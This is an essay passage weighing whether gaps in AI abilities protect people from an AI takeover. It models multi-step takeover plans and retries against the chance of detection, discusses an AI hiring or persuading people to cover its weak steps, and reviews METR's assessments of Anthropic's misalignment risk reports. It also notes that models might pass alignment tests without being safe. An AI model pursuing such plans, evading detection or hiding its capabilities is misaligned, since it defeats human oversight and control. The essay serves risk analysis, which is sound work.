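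OpenAI and Anthropic said that the findings of their nonpublic cryptography research "aren't an immediate threat to the public". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the statement as strong evidence that cryptography is not about to collapse, although the companies recommend a faster move to the new standards.

A mathematical discovery like this can affect banks, hospitals and governments at once, because they rely on many of the same algorithms. A model that could not do an office job for a month might still make such a discovery. Earlier, in July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, but neither attack affected any system in use.

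People kept control throughout the December case. Researchers ran the tests, told the US government and restricted access to the results. Finding the weaknesses early also gives defenders time to replace the affected cryptography. The case supports the claim that one strong ability can have very wide effects, but it does not show that one ability is enough for a takeover.

### Plans with many steps

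A takeover would presumably take many steps, and a plan can fail at any of them. If it has six necessary steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds

0.9<sup>6</sup> = 53%

of the time. One bad step matters far more than several good ones, as the table shows.

| Six necessary steps | Chance that the plan succeeds |
|---|---|
| Each succeeds 90% of the time | 53% |
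| Five succeed 90% of the time and one 10% | 6% |
| Five always succeed and one succeeds 10% of the time | 10% |
| Each succeeds 90% of the time, and the planner can try each step twice | 94% |
| Each succeeds 90% of the time, but all succeed or fail together | 90% |

Uneven abilities in a machine could therefore protect people. A machine that was brilliant at mathematics and strategy but bad at one thing its plan required would usually fail, and getting even better at mathematics would hardly help. For this version of the sceptical argument to hold, people only have to stay ahead at something a takeover requires.

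The last row shows that the multiplication can give too low a figure. If a system capable enough for the first step is usually capable enough for the rest, the true figure will be closer to 90% than to 53%. The machine can also choose a plan that avoids its weak points, so a sceptic has to show that *every* workable plan includes a step it does badly.

Kelly offers a candidate for such a step. He uses the word "thinkism" for the mistaken belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Nobody can discover how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, since a cell's metabolism cannot run faster. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they are faster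 than reality only because they leave things out, and someone has to check them against real experiments.

Suppose a new drug takes two years of thinking and eight years of trials. Thinking a thousand times faster would only cut the total from ten years to slightly more than eight. But a cleverer scientist might also need fewer experiments. If the trials ran in four two-year rounds and better choices made two of them unnecessary, the work would take about four years. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly in this way, and denies only that discovery will be instant.

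The same slowness applies to factories and supply chains. AI systems need chips, electricity and repairs, and people do most of the work of providing them. An AI that harmed the people who run power stations would soon lose its power supply. This makes a sudden takeover much less plausible until robots can do such work, and it gives people time to notice a slower takeover.

Slowness can also put people at a disadvantage. The cryptographic discoveries were mathematical, so nobody had to build a factory or wait for cells to grow, but replacing the affected cryptography takes much longer. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their own over several years, and even after bringing the work forward "aggressively", they expect it to last into the first half of 2027.

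### Filling a gap

A system that lacks an ability might get the work done by hiring or persuading people who have it. A dictator, for example, cannot run the power stations, command every regiment and collect the taxes by himself. He need not be better than his subjects at any of these jobs, because he stays in power as long as engineers, soldiers and officials keep working for him. If they all stopped, he would fall, but each may be afraid to stop first. An AI's dependence on human workers therefore protects people only if the workers know what is happening and can refuse together.

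Hiring people fails when they learn what the work is for and refuse to do it, or when banks and employers check who is giving the orders. It also becomes riskier as more people are involved, since any of them may report the plan. If each of 50 helpers had a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody would do so would be about 8%. A system that cannot do a job may also be unable to tell whether the person it hired has done it well.

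Carlsmith notes that developers can duplicate and edit artificial systems much more easily than brains. Copies help when a system is short of time, as when thousands of agents divide up a research problem, but they help much less when it lacks an ability, because every copy lacks it too. A thousand copies of KataGo, for example, would all have the same weakness at Go. Each copy also needs chips and power to run, so whoever controls a data centre can limit the number of copies.

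A system can also try again after a failure. Three independent attempts at the plan with a 53% chance of success would succeed at least once 90% of the time. But attempts are not independent if they fail for the same reason, and a failed attempt may alert people. Suppose people have a chance d of noticing each failure and stopping the system for good. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the system can otherwise keep trying, its chance of eventual success is

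p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If a plan has a 53% chance of success per attempt and people notice half of all failures, retrying until a failure is noticed raises the chance of success to 69%. For the plan with one step that succeeds only 10% of the time, the chance is 11%. If people notice 90% of failures, the chances fall to 56% and 7%, hardly better than with a single attempt. Retrying therefore helps most where failures do little harm and go unnoticed, as in working on a mathematical problem.

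All three ways of filling a gap depend on what people allow. Narayanan and Kapoor propose limiting AI's power, and controls on money, computing and access can keep a gap open after the machine's own abilities have improved. But such a gap results from policy, and people have to maintain it.

### Reassurance that expires

AI companies already cite their models' limits as evidence of safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that developers did not intend. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", and later claims concern the models' alignment and the company's safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the risk as of July was low.

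METR published its review of that conclusion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

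The review was fairly light, since the reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions.

In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions and, on an open-ended research task, chose poor measures of success. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tasks were too easy to show the upper limit of the model's abilities, so METR based this judgement partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

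A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also cited limited capabilities as a reassurance, but it concerned the much weaker models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The safety margin seems to have narrowed since then. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It adds that models now score too close to the maximum on the company's best task-based tests of automated research for those tests to measure further progress.

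In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger of AI speeding up its own development. This time METR had extensive private data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Reassurance of this kind holds only while the limits remain. If agents' time horizons double every four months, they nearly double between 15 July and the publication of that review on 5 November. Progress may also be uneven. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its assessment that relevant capabilities "might change suddenly with scale". Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. She adds that it is hard to tell whether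 good results on alignment tests mean that models are safe or only that training has taught them to pass.

The three ways of reasoning about gaps can give very different deadlines. Suppose a takeover would require three abilities, which machines will reach in one, two and four years, while people stay ahead at something unrelated for ten. Anyone who thinks a takeover requires dominance will expect ten safe years. The weakest-step argument gives four years. If a machine could hire people to supply the slowest of the three abilities, the deadline would fall to two years. After that, safety would depend on alignment, safeguards and limits on AI's power, and METR's reviewers did not think alignment and safeguards were yet the main reason for the low risk.
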